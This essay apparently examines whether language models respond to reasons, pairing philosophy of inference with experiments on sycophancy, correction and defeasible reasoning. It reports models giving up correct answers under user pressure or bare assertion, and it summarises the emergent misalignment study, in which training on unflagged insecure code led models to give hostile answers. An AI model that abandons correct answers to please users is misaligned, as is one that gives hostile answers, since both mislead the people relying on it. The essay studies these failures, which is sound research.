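Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to include reasons in their training. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude that it uses in training. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It worries that narrow, unexplained rules will generalise badly. For example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to put protecting itself before helping people.

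If Claude had to follow the constitution by consulting it, Wittgenstein's regress would apply to the explanations as much as to the rules, since a reason stated in words also has to be applied. The regress doesn't arise if the document shapes Claude's habits, as part of an upbringing. Anthropic concedes that Claude's agreement with the document is weak evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped produce that agreement. People's approval of the values they grew up with is weak evidence for the same reason, although most people also meet others who grew up differently.

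An experiment from 2025 suggests that reasons in the training text can change what a model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained models on thousands of programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The models then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other models trained on the same flawed code did not become hostile when the requests were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security.

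The answers were the same in both cases, so the stated purpose made the difference. The second group of models may have understood the purpose as a justification, or words about teaching may have linked the flawed code with harmless contexts. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding a purpose that sounded just as respectable but didn't justify writing insecure code, and seeing whether it protected the models equally well.

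### The argument from regularity

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, as Sambrotta presents it, uses Brandom's criticism of regularism against language models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a claim, a speaker must follow the norms of inference that connect it with other claims.
2. Training gives a model only statistical regularities in how words occur together.
3. Conforming to a regularity, however complex, is not the same as following a norm.
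4. So a model does not understand the claims it produces.

On this view, chatbots can offer reasons, respond to challenges and take back what they have said without acting for reasons. The chatbot's withdrawal of its claim about 91 would be one more regularity in its behavior.

Step 3 is plausible, but regular behaviour doesn't rule out following a norm. Someone who adds 2 correctly all day also behaves regularly, and a neuroscientist could perhaps describe everything she did without mentioning norms. If she is following a rule, something else must be true of her. The argument therefore depends on the word "only" in step 2, and its defender has to say what people have that models lack. Sambrotta says it is normative status, which means that people can undertake commitments and others can hold them to those commitments.

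Brandom explains normative statuses by people's attitudes, that is, by how they treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Marchettoni doubts that this account goes beyond regularities in behaviour, because treating a performance as incorrect means being disposed to punish it in some way, and dispositions are a matter of behaviour. He imagines traffic in which drivers express disapproval only by sounding their horns. An observer could list the manoeuvres that make each driver sound her horn, and the list would record all the drivers' attitudes without using any normative words.

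Brandom has two replies. The first is that "punishment" is itself a normative word, since punishing someone means doing something bad to them. Marchettoni grants this but says that one can still identify the behaviour without using the word. Brandom's second reply is that some sanctions change only a person's standing, as when others withdraw a permission, and need not involve any reward or injury that an observer could describe in neutral terms. Marchettoni answers that we can expect people to adjust their behaviour after such a sanction, so the observer can extend the list.

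The list leaves out whether a driver deserved to be honked at. Marchettoni thinks Brandom also struggles to account for this. If correctness comes from attitudes, it is hard to see how every driver on the road could be wrong to honk at a proper manoeuvre.

This makes the regularity argument much harder to defend. If attitudes are dispositions, a model with the right dispositions to challenge, defend and withdraw claims would have what people have. If attitudes involve something more, nobody can tell whether models lack it until someone says what it is. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues that any AI system able to exchange reasons with others, as Brandom's game requires, can have a place in the space of reasons. According to the paper, the complexity of neural networks does not prevent this. A critic could accept that the ability to exchange reasons is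 the right condition and still deny that any current model meets it.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian looked for the difference in the thinker instead of in her community. Under his taking condition, a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. The pupil who reacts to a frown fails this condition, and so does Tom, who guessed that the apple was ripe and found his reasons afterwards. Millière and Buckner point out that such demanding accounts treat reasoning as something a subject does with her beliefs and intentions. On these accounts, language models cannot reason if they have no beliefs or intentions.

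It is difficult to say what "taking" is. It cannot simply be another belief, because of a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. With different premises, it goes like this:

- A: 7 divides 91.
- B: If 7 divides a number greater than 7, that number is not prime.
- Z: 91 is not prime.

The tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles adds a premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z is true. The tortoise accepts C as well and asks why A, B and C together oblige him to accept Z. Achilles can keep adding such premises forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without first adding another premise.

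So if the pupil's taking A and B to support Z were only a belief that they support it, that belief would be another extra premise, like the tortoise's. Boghossian was aware of this problem and was inclined to treat rule-following as basic, meaning that philosophers cannot explain it in other terms. If it is basic, his condition describes the difference between the two pupils but doesn't provide a way to detect that difference in a person or a model.

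Other philosophers think the condition is too demanding because it rules out unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. Millière and Buckner describe several alternatives that look for the difference in how a system gets from one state to the next. Nicholas Shea distinguishes transitions that depend on one particular content from procedures that work whatever the content is. A model that has learnt to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learnt a transition that depends on that content. Someone who concludes Q from "if P then Q" and P is using a general procedure, which works the same way whether P and Q are about primes or cats.

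Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that the states must have parts arranged as in a sentence, and that the rule must be logical and tend to preserve truth. On Buckner's own account, which is the most inclusive of these, an animal can reason by judging similarities between rich representations, such as mental maps, without using sentences or strict logic.

None of these accounts leads to Carroll's regress, because the procedure can operate without being a premise. Their weakness is that following a general procedure may not be enough for acting for a reason. A pocket calculator multiplies the same way whatever the numbers are, but few people would say it has a reason for its answer. Millière and Buckner find it increasingly plausible that networks of the kind used in language models can meet some of the less demanding standards, at least in principle. Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones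 that produce its answers is a separate question.

### Four meanings of "it only simulates"

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that shows why good answers may not be enough. It stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. To reply, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and prints the next line. If a user could choose among a thousand remarks at each of ten turns, the store would need to cover 10³⁰ sequences, so nobody could build the machine. If it existed, it could discuss the number 91 as well as any mathematician, yet most people who consider it agree that the only intelligence involved is that of its programmers.

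Language models are not lookup tables. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that is not in their training data. Block's machine still helps to separate four things critics may mean when they say a model only simulates responsiveness to reasons.

| What the critic means | What would refute it | Does it apply to Block's machine? |
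|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is of the wrong kind | Finding that general procedures for handling reasons produce the answers | Yes |
| No norm applies to the system | Showing that the system itself can make mistakes and owe reasons | Only partly, since an entry can be wrong |
| It plays a character who responds to reasons | Showing that the character's conclusions guide the rest of what the system does | Yes, and its programmers wrote the part |
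| Its sensitivity fails in unfamiliar cases | Success with problems unlike those in its training | No, until the stored conversations run out |

The last row is the most surprising. Within its limit, the machine never encounters an unfamiliar conversation, so it cannot fail in one. Anyone who thinks it merely simulates reasoning must therefore judge it on more than how well it answers.

### The wrong kind of mechanism

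In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) examine abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, in text-only models that work by predicting tokens. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn supposes that it rained, though a neighbour may have used a sprinkler. A model can produce the same explanation, but they argue that it does so by sampling from patterns it has learnt from people's explanations, without testing the hypothesis against the world.

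Randomness cannot be the main reason to deny that a language model reasons. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that a system can always choose the most probable token, which removes the sampling without changing the network. They also give an example that weakens the inference that a process described statistically involves no reasoning. A man tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit only when it comes up heads. His clothes look random to his neighbours, but someone who sees the coin can predict them exactly. A process can therefore be random under one description and not under another. Similarly, a model might sample a likely next word and, in working out which words are likely, check whether 7 divides 91.

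A critic could say that the network stores associations and has no general procedures. This can be tested, but a strict version of the objection would count against people too. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although the premises do not establish it. A 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues found that language models make similar mistakes and do better when the valid conclusion is also believable. People evidently combine general procedures with associations, so a fair critic would ask how much of each a model uses.

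### Norms that apply to the system

The second charge is ambiguous. In a weak sense, norms apply to many things that have no concepts, as when we say that a clock ought to strike on the hour. In this sense they also apply to Block's machine, where a wrong entry would be an error like a misprint in a book of tables.

Whether a model can make mistakes of its own is partly an empirical question. Millière and Buckner describe a test for one kind of mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a classifier to read the subject's grammatical number from the model's internal activity. If the classifier finds "plural", they shift the activity towards "singular" and leave everything else alone. If the model then writes the correct verb, it probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. This conclusion depends on a theory of what the internal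 state is supposed to represent, which Millière and Buckner suggest the model's training history could supply.

A mistake of that kind doesn't make the model answerable to anyone, and those who make the second charge usually mean that it isn't answerable. *Asymmetric Communication* says that models produce candidate moves in Brandom's game and humans determine what standing those moves have. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn make the related claim that only something other agents can sanction can make assertions.

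No test of a model's answers alone could refute this charge, because it is about the model's place among people. For the same reason, it is a poor argument that the model lacks a capacity. Courts have refused to hear the testimony of slaves, but this did not make slaves any less able to weigh evidence. If standing depended only on how others treat a speaker, people who were wrongly ignored would not count as reasoners. A critic can avoid this result by saying that slaves had standing because they *deserved* a hearing. But the obvious explanation of why they deserved one is that they could respond to reasons, and if so, standing cannot be used to decide whether a model has that capacity.

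### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They give the example of a guessing game in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user asks questions until it reveals what the object was. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. They suggest that a model likewise keeps many possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. On this view, the character in the exchange about 91 sees the point of the objection and gives way, and the model supplies that character's words.

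In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks what a user is addressing. The network is a poor candidate, since it takes part in many conversations at once and may output that 91 is prime in one and that it isn't in another. A particular computer is no better, because successive replies may come from different machines. Chalmers prefers something that lasts through a single conversation. He allows it "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if one can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it really has them. If training has made a character stable enough, he thinks the system may realise that character and not merely pretend to be it. If the claim that 91 is prime were withdrawn later in the same conversation, the speaker withdrawing it would then be the one that made it, though that speaker would not exist in anyone else's conversation.

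The two accounts disagree most about whether anything holds the beliefs that a chatbot expresses, and less about its inferences. An actor can play a doctor without knowing any medicine because someone else wrote the lines, but an actor improvising the part of a strong chess player against a strong opponent has to find strong moves. Similarly, if a model plays a character who accepts good objections and rejects bad ones, and no text it has seen contains the reply, something in the system must be distinguishing the good objections from the bad. Role-play can explain why a chatbot sounds sincere, but it cannot explain this ability.

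Cappelen and Dever defend a realist view by arguing that people reliably and literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and so are entitled to credit them with the beliefs that answering involves. This is not enough to rebut Shanahan and his colleagues, who describe chatbots as playing characters, because people also say that Hamlet answers Polonius. A better test would be whether the character's conclusions are applied in other tasks. Suppose a chatbot agrees that 91 is not prime and, later in the same conversation, writes a program that needs a list of the primes below 100. If the list includes 91, the earlier agreement was superficial.

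People can respond to reasons while playing a part. A barrister arguing for a client she believes is guilty has to follow the evidence closely to do it well, even though she doesn't believe her conclusion.

### Failure in unfamiliar cases

The fourth charge is that models handle reasons well only when a problem resembles their training. Statisticians distinguish interpolation, handling cases similar to those already seen, from extrapolation, handling cases that are not. The feathers puzzle suggests that models have often been better at interpolation. But in a 2025 study that Millière and Buckner cite, models were trained only on sentences in which the verb came right next to its subject. They could still make the two agree when many words separated them, so they had learnt something more general than the pattern in their examples.

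This charge is a matter of degree. People also fail in unfamiliar cases, as most did when Wason's card test used letters and numbers. If one such failure showed that someone was only simulating reasoning, very few people would count as reasoners. A critic therefore has to say how far a capacity must extend, and apply the same standard to people.

The difference between the familiar case and the unfamiliar one also matters. In most conversations, a good reason for changing an answer comes with a user's objection. To separate the two, an experimenter can ask two models a question about a number, with an answer neither could have memorised, and then give one a sound objection and the other an unsound one in the same confident tone.

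## Do language models respond to arguments or to pressure?

A model that responds to reasons must change its answer more often after sound objections than after unsound ones or disagreement without an argument. Counting only how often it accepts sound objections can't show this, because a model that always gave way to the user would accept them all.

### What a fair test needs

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far new evidence should move someone who already has an opinion. Take an example with invented numbers. A model is 70% confident that a large number is prime, which means odds of 7 to 3. A user then reports a test result that is six times likelier if the model is wrong than if it is right. The rule divides the odds by six:

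7/3 ÷ 6 = 7/18

Odds of 7 to 18 are a probability of 7/25, so the model's confidence should fall to 28%. If the user had only asked "are you sure?", the model's confidence should barely have changed. People may ask that a little more often about wrong answers than right ones. If they ask it 1.1 times as often about wrong answers, the model's confidence should fall to about 68%.

Bayes' rule suits evidence from other people better than proofs, such as the objection that 7 times 13 is 91. Anyone who checks that multiplication should give up the claim that 91 is prime altogether. Bayes' rule explains little about the checking, because it assumes a thinker who has already done all the arithmetic.

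Now suppose that an experimenter challenges two models 300 times each, again with invented results:

| Challenge | Revisions by model A | Revisions by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound objections to wrong answers | 80 | 32 |
| 100 unsound objections to right answers | 10 | 32 |
| 100 times "are you sure?" after right answers | 6 | 32 |
| All 300 | 96 | 96 |

Both models revise 32% of their answers, but only model A distinguishes sound objections from unsound ones. A model that never revised its answers would look the least sycophantic, but it would be no better than model B at making that distinction.

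Another possible explanation for model A's record is that any challenge makes it work out the answer again, which corrects its mistakes and leaves its right answers alone. This would fit the record because the sound objections all followed wrong answers. To rule this out, an experimenter also needs bad arguments for true conclusions, such as "91 is not prime, because no number ending in 1 is prime" (11 and 31 are prime). If this argument persuaded the model as often as the divisor argument did, the soundness of the divisor argument would not explain why the model changed its answer.

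Experiments also need to control for the tone of an objection. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a design that holds a criticism constant while varying its wording from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". *Who Flips?* (2026) removes the disagreeing user and gives seven leading models only the counterargument.

### The same argument in conversation and side by side

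Early experiments mostly challenged models' answers without offering any argument. When Philippe Laban and colleagues did this in the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, the models' overall accuracy always fell. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) cite this result and ask why models that change their answers so easily in conversation are still quite good at judging which of two answers is better.

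They put multiple-choice questions from five collections to eight models, including GPT-4.1 and three Llama models. When another model had reached a different answer, they used its reasoning as the objection. The model they were testing was right about half the time, and when it was wrong, the objection argued for the right answer. The model met the objection either as the user's next remark or in a single prompt that set the two answers side by side and asked which was more accurate. The averages across the eight models were as follows:

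| How the model met the other answer | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 points |
| From a user, with the full argument | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 points |
| From a user, answer only, formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 points |
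| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 points |

The first two rows use the same arguments, so the quality of the arguments cannot explain the difference. GPT-4.1 gave up 13.4% of its right answers in a side-by-side comparison and 23.5% when a user presented the same argument. Seven of the eight models were easier to persuade in conversation, while GPT-4o mini was harder.

The wording of a rebuttal affected how often models gave way much more than it affected how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. "The answer should be …" contains no argument, yet it changed far more answers than the full argument did. Models abandoned wrong answers 15 to 25 points more often than right ones under every wording. This gap could hardly have been large for the blunt assertion, since models gave up nearly all their wrong answers. It was about 15 points even when a rebuttal gave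 only the other answer, presumably because models were less confident of their wrong answers. Adding the full argument increased it by only about six points.

To test whether the arguments themselves had an effect, Kim and Khashabi also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher where the tested model changed its answer, and the model's original argument scored 2.58 points higher where it did not. This fits the view that models respond to the quality of reasoning. But a judge that can identify the right answer may give higher scores to whichever argument reaches it, so the scores may partly measure whether the conclusion is correct.

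The model was also asked to answer the formal rebuttals with only a letter, so it could not check the objection in writing. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this restriction matters. When models of up to 8 billion parameters gave short replies, a single tendency to change answers governed both giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones. When the models had room to finish their reasoning, the two no longer depended on a single tendency, and in most settings the models corrected more answers than they spoiled. The challenge in these tests gave no information, so the improvement must have come from thinking again, not from anything the user said. This is good evidence for the explanation that model A simply redoes its work when challenged.

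### Advice and an ideal observer

To judge whether a model changed its mind too readily, we need to know how confident it was at first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked it which of two latitudes was right for a city, and calculated its confidence from the scores it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another model, with a stated record of accuracy, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The other model was invented, so they could combine any advice with any record. When Gemma decided again, they either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They could not have hidden the first answer from people, who would remember it.

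The model was sensitive to advice in roughly the right way. It changed its answer more often when the advice disagreed with it, and more often still when the adviser had a better record. But it moved too far. Someone who is 80% sure and hears the opposite from a source that is right 70% of the time should still be about 63% sure and keep her answer:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched answers more often than not after such advice unless its initial confidence was at least about 96%. Advice from a source that was right half the time should have had no effect, since there were only two options, but Gemma still switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 77%. Some of these switches would have happened without advice because the model's sampling was partly random. Random sampling does not explain the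 change in its confidence, which moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would predict after opposing advice and 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice.

Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, even when the advice contained no information. That answer already reflected all the information the model had, so the model was in effect counting the same evidence twice.

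In a simpler task, the experimenters asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer, which was always right, 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw.

Kumaran and colleagues compare this with a tendency in people called choice-supportive bias. In a 2007 experiment, people decided which way a field of moving dots was going overall, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned towards that decision. In both cases, the bias seems to depend on the choice being one's own. When the experimenters told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, showing it no longer made a difference.

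People also tend to give extra weight to information that agrees with them, which psychologists call confirmation bias, whereas Gemma gave extra weight to disagreement. The similarity to people is therefore only partial. The comparison also rests on separate experiments with different tasks, since no human participants answered the latitude questions. It doesn't justify holding the model to a lower or higher standard than people.

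This experiment shows that a model can be sensitive to how reliable a source is. The imaginary adviser never gave any reasons, so the experiment does not test whether the model would tell a good argument from a bad one.

*BASIL* (2025) also compares models with Bayes' rule. It found that sycophancy nearly always reduced the error when a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, and increased it when the model had already moved too far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence supports 60% confidence in a user's claim, but a cautious model stops at 45%. The user then says that he believes the claim, and the model goes up to 58%. It is now closer to the right figure, but because it deferred to him. McDowell would not count this as rational responsiveness, since the evidence was not the reason for the improvement, but an experimenter who saw only the final confidence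 would miss that.

### Pleasing the user or trusting the source

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, and that the networks developers train to predict these ratings also favor agreement with the user. This suggests that models give way to users because training has taught them to seek approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this explanation overstates the user's role.

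One study tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that the models had answered correctly. It added a claim to each question that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a user's unsupported opinion more often than a neutral third party's. But they followed an expert or a reference work much more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often the better its stated record was. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

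The experimenters also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see their answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. They checked separately that the models understood who the audience was. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. If the models had been giving way to please the user, we would expect them to do so less when the user could not see the answer. Training on people's ratings may still have produced a habit of giving way, which could then operate whether or not there was anyone to please.

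These results make factual sycophancy look more like misplaced trust than flattery, and trusting a source can be a way of responding to reasons. When Ana withdrew her claim about the raspberry, she could repeat Ben's claim on his authority. Similarly, a model has a reason to accept a false answer that appears to come from a textbook, even though the experimenters made up the attribution. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. By that standard, the mistake in factual sycophancy is giving a user's bare opinion too much weight.

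Changing the audience tests what influences a model's answers, not whether the model owes anyone a justification. A witness who says the same thing whether or not the judge is in the room is still answerable to the court. If the models had given the user and the grader different answers, that would have suggested they were trying to please their audience, but it would not have proved that they were answerable to the user.

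### Good arguments and persuasive ones

A textbook's support for an answer gives the model a reason to believe it but no argument to examine. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested arguments on one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, using questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary trials. Ni added a note naming a wrong answer, sometimes followed by an argument for it that Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible.

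Without a note, the model made mistakes about 1% of the time. A bare note just after the answer options raised this to 21.7%, and adding the false argument to the note raised it to 40.4%, so the argument had an effect beyond naming the answer. When Ni moved the argument and its note to just before the question, the error rate rose to 67.2%, but the bare note caused fewer errors there than after the options.

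Putting a bad argument before the question does not make it better, so the model was responding to something besides the argument's merits. It is less clear how far being persuaded at all counts against the model, since a person who could not find the flaw in a clever argument might reasonably lose confidence too. The model also had its usual extended reasoning switched off and was asked for an explanation of only two to four sentences, so it may have had too little room to find the flaw.

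Other models might do much better. Ni cites a 2026 comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. However, a model that rejects nearly every false note might also reject true ones.

Ni therefore also tested corrections on questions the model had first answered wrongly. The model corrected 80% of these mistakes when given a bare note with the right answer, but only 23% when the prompt also contained its earlier reasoning and wrong conclusion. Seeing an earlier worked answer similarly made the model less likely to abandon a correct conclusion, even when Ni presented that answer as someone else's.

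This result seems to conflict with Gemma's, since Gemma stopped favoring an answer once it was attributed to another model. One difference is that Gemma was shown only a letter, while Qwen was shown an argument. Ni also mentions a 2026 study by Huang in which a worked derivation protected a correct answer but a value alone did not. Written reasoning apparently makes a model keep an answer, no matter who wrote the reasoning and even when it is wrong.

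In law, people can disagree about the right answer but agree that one side argued better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models acting as judges. The quality of the legal arguments, as opposed to rhetorical skill, had a significant effect in fewer than a third of the set-ups, though these included all four Claude models in the study. The paper calls this suggestive evidence and draws no general conclusion. The lack of a significant effect in the other set-ups does not show that quality made no difference there.

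*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) looks at what models write when they reconsider an answer. A panel of judges, who were not told which answer was correct, rated whether each final response contained genuine reasoning. They rated all 121 of one model's capitulations as non-genuine, along with 49.4% of its 89 successful corrections. If the ratings are right, the model often corrected a wrong answer without showing that it understood why the new one was right.

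However, the rating scale gives the lowest score to a response that accepts the challenge without offering any valid resistance, even when the challenge is correct. If a user points out that 7 times 13 is 91, the model has no valid resistance to offer, and "you're right, so 91 isn't prime" is a good reply. Some of the corrections may have been like this. The ratings also cover only what the model wrote, and its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

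### Reducing sycophancy without making models stubborn

Developers want models to resist pressure and still accept correction. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the models that did better at one did worse at the other. A user's suggestion changed Claude Opus 5's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5's in 78%, which makes Opus 5 far less sycophantic on the usual measure. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still changed its answer in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

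Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly, as a well-informed person might. That would justify resisting false suggestions, but not keeping wrong answers when a reliable source corrects them. Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between the user and the source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5, although it followed the user far too often. A developer who looked only at sycophancy would choose Opus 5 without noticing that it distinguished less between the two.

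Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both behaviours in four small open models. To apply pressure, they said that they thought a wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. To provide evidence, they gave it a reference note, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. They also presented the same note as the user's own opinion. These are the averages across four sets of questions:

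| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they used real evidence to correct wrong ones. Qwen3 did the opposite, by a margin of nearly 37 points. The two rates are not perfectly comparable, because a model may also be less able to use evidence on the questions it gets wrong. Still, comparing them comes closer to the discrimination test than a single rate of sycophancy does. Every model also made less use of the same information when the user presented it as an opinion (last column), which counts against the idea that models just agree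 with users.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep their right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 gave way by 32.9 points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself after a reference note by 53.7 points. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training reduced giving way by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6. Training on both behaviours together helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve in both respects on at least one set of questions.

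Instructions had similar side effects in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. Models told not to be sycophantic towards users also followed reliable sources less often. To find out why, the researchers studied two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and identified 1,000 weights in each, about one in ten million, that supported giving way to a user. Setting these weights to zero made the models less sycophantic and hardly changed their general abilities, but it also made them less responsive to credible sources, including correct ones. A separate search for weights that supported learning from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000.

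We would expect some shared machinery, since a model has to take in a claim before it can assess it. Similarly, a person who lost her hearing would become less responsive to both good and bad objections, even if she could tell them apart. The overlap therefore doesn't show that these models cannot tell pressure from evidence. The search also found many weights that the two behaviours did not share. Repeating the search for sycophancy with different examples recovered 70–85% of the original weights, so chance variation does not account for all of the difference. The more worrying evidence is that training and instructions often changed both behaviours together, though they could in principle have changed only how the models assess claims.

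### Evidence that defeats a conclusion

In most of these experiments, the model is told which other answer someone prefers. A harder test gives the model a new fact and leaves it to work out that its conclusion no longer follows. The cat that has lost a leg is a simple case. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates longer cases from invented words, so that a model cannot rely on what it remembers about cats. For example, a conversation might include the statements that things of one made-up kind normally have a certain property, that Atool is of that kind, and later that Atool is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether the conclusion still holds. A formal procedure determines the right answer.

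Most of the nine models tested did much worse with facts that defeated their current belief than with facts that supported it. The most extreme case was GPT-5.1 on problems about rules with exceptions. When a new fact defeated a conclusion it had just affirmed, it answered correctly only 3.5% of the time, compared with about 97% for facts that supported its belief.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It is consistent with the finding that Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice, because the tasks were different. Opposing advice names the other answer, so the model only has to adopt it. In *DERELAB*, the model has to work out what the new fact implies. This suggests that models may change their minds too easily when someone states a conclusion and not easily enough when they have to draw it themselves. That pattern would count heavily against the claim that models respond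 to reasons, but different models produced the two results, and nobody seems to have tested both on the same one.

Extended reasoning sometimes helped a great deal. Without it, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones, but switching it on reduced the gap to less than one point. GPT-5 mini, however, also reasons before it answers, and it had a 67-point gap on the same problems. It had almost no gap on problems about which properties members of a category inherit, so a model's ability to withdraw a conclusion can depend heavily on the kind of problem.

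The experimenters also asked how each new fact affected the conclusion. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it judged the conclusion itself correctly only 20.3% of the time. The club treasurer made a similar mistake when he agreed that the unpaid invoice was genuine but still said that the accounts balanced.

A model that says a fact weakens a conclusion but still accepts the conclusion may be using "weakens" in its everyday sense. In ordinary English, a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so someone can consistently say "that weakens the case" and "I still think so". The formal procedure, however, treats these particular facts as overturning the conclusion. Gemma 4 31B's grasp of which facts defeat a conclusion was also not very firm. Its accuracy in recognising them fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when the experimenters asked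 about a fact's effect before asking whether the conclusion held.

No people took the *DERELAB* tests, so nobody knows how well people would do with the same made-up words. The comparison with the treasurer is also limited, because he was answerable to the members for his inconsistency, whereas *DERELAB* measures only how often a model's answers are inconsistent. A high score would show that the model revises its conclusions when it should, but not that anyone was entitled to demand this of it.

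### Following a correction through

A model that withdraws a claim should also revise any work that depended on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they revised their work:

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

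In coding, models agreed more often than they changed the code, perhaps because one mistaken assumption can affect many parts of a program and is harder to correct there than in a paragraph. In writing, they revised more often than they acknowledged the correction. Saying "you're right" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of mind. The figures are percentages of all tasks in each group, so they do not show how often a model acknowledged a particular correction and then ignored it, but they do show that models usually did more than apologize.

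A model that gives the corrected answer may still retain the old one. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested this with short texts that gave one day for a meeting and then corrected it to another. Each text continued with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and the study measured the probability of each day as the next word.

In eight of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, a day that the text had stated and then withdrawn still made the model more likely to predict it. The odds of the withdrawn day against the correct one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as with a control text. The correction did have an effect, because blocking the answer from drawing on the correcting sentence strengthened the bias toward the withdrawn day in all nine models. In six of the models, the withdrawn day influenced the answer through the words that came after it, including the correction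 itself.

A model can assign a higher probability to the wrong day without giving it as the answer. If the odds against the wrong day were a thousand to one in the control text, making it ten times as likely would still leave them at about a hundred to one. But a model makes many such predictions in a longer task, and the withdrawn claim could reappear in any of them.

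## Are the reasons models give the reasons that move them?

A model that corrects itself usually gives a reason, but that reason may not be what changed its answer. For example, a model might retract its claim that 91 is prime and explain that 7 divides it. It may have changed its answer because the user sounded confident, and added the argument only because corrections usually come with explanations. In that case it was not responding to the argument, even if the argument was good. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

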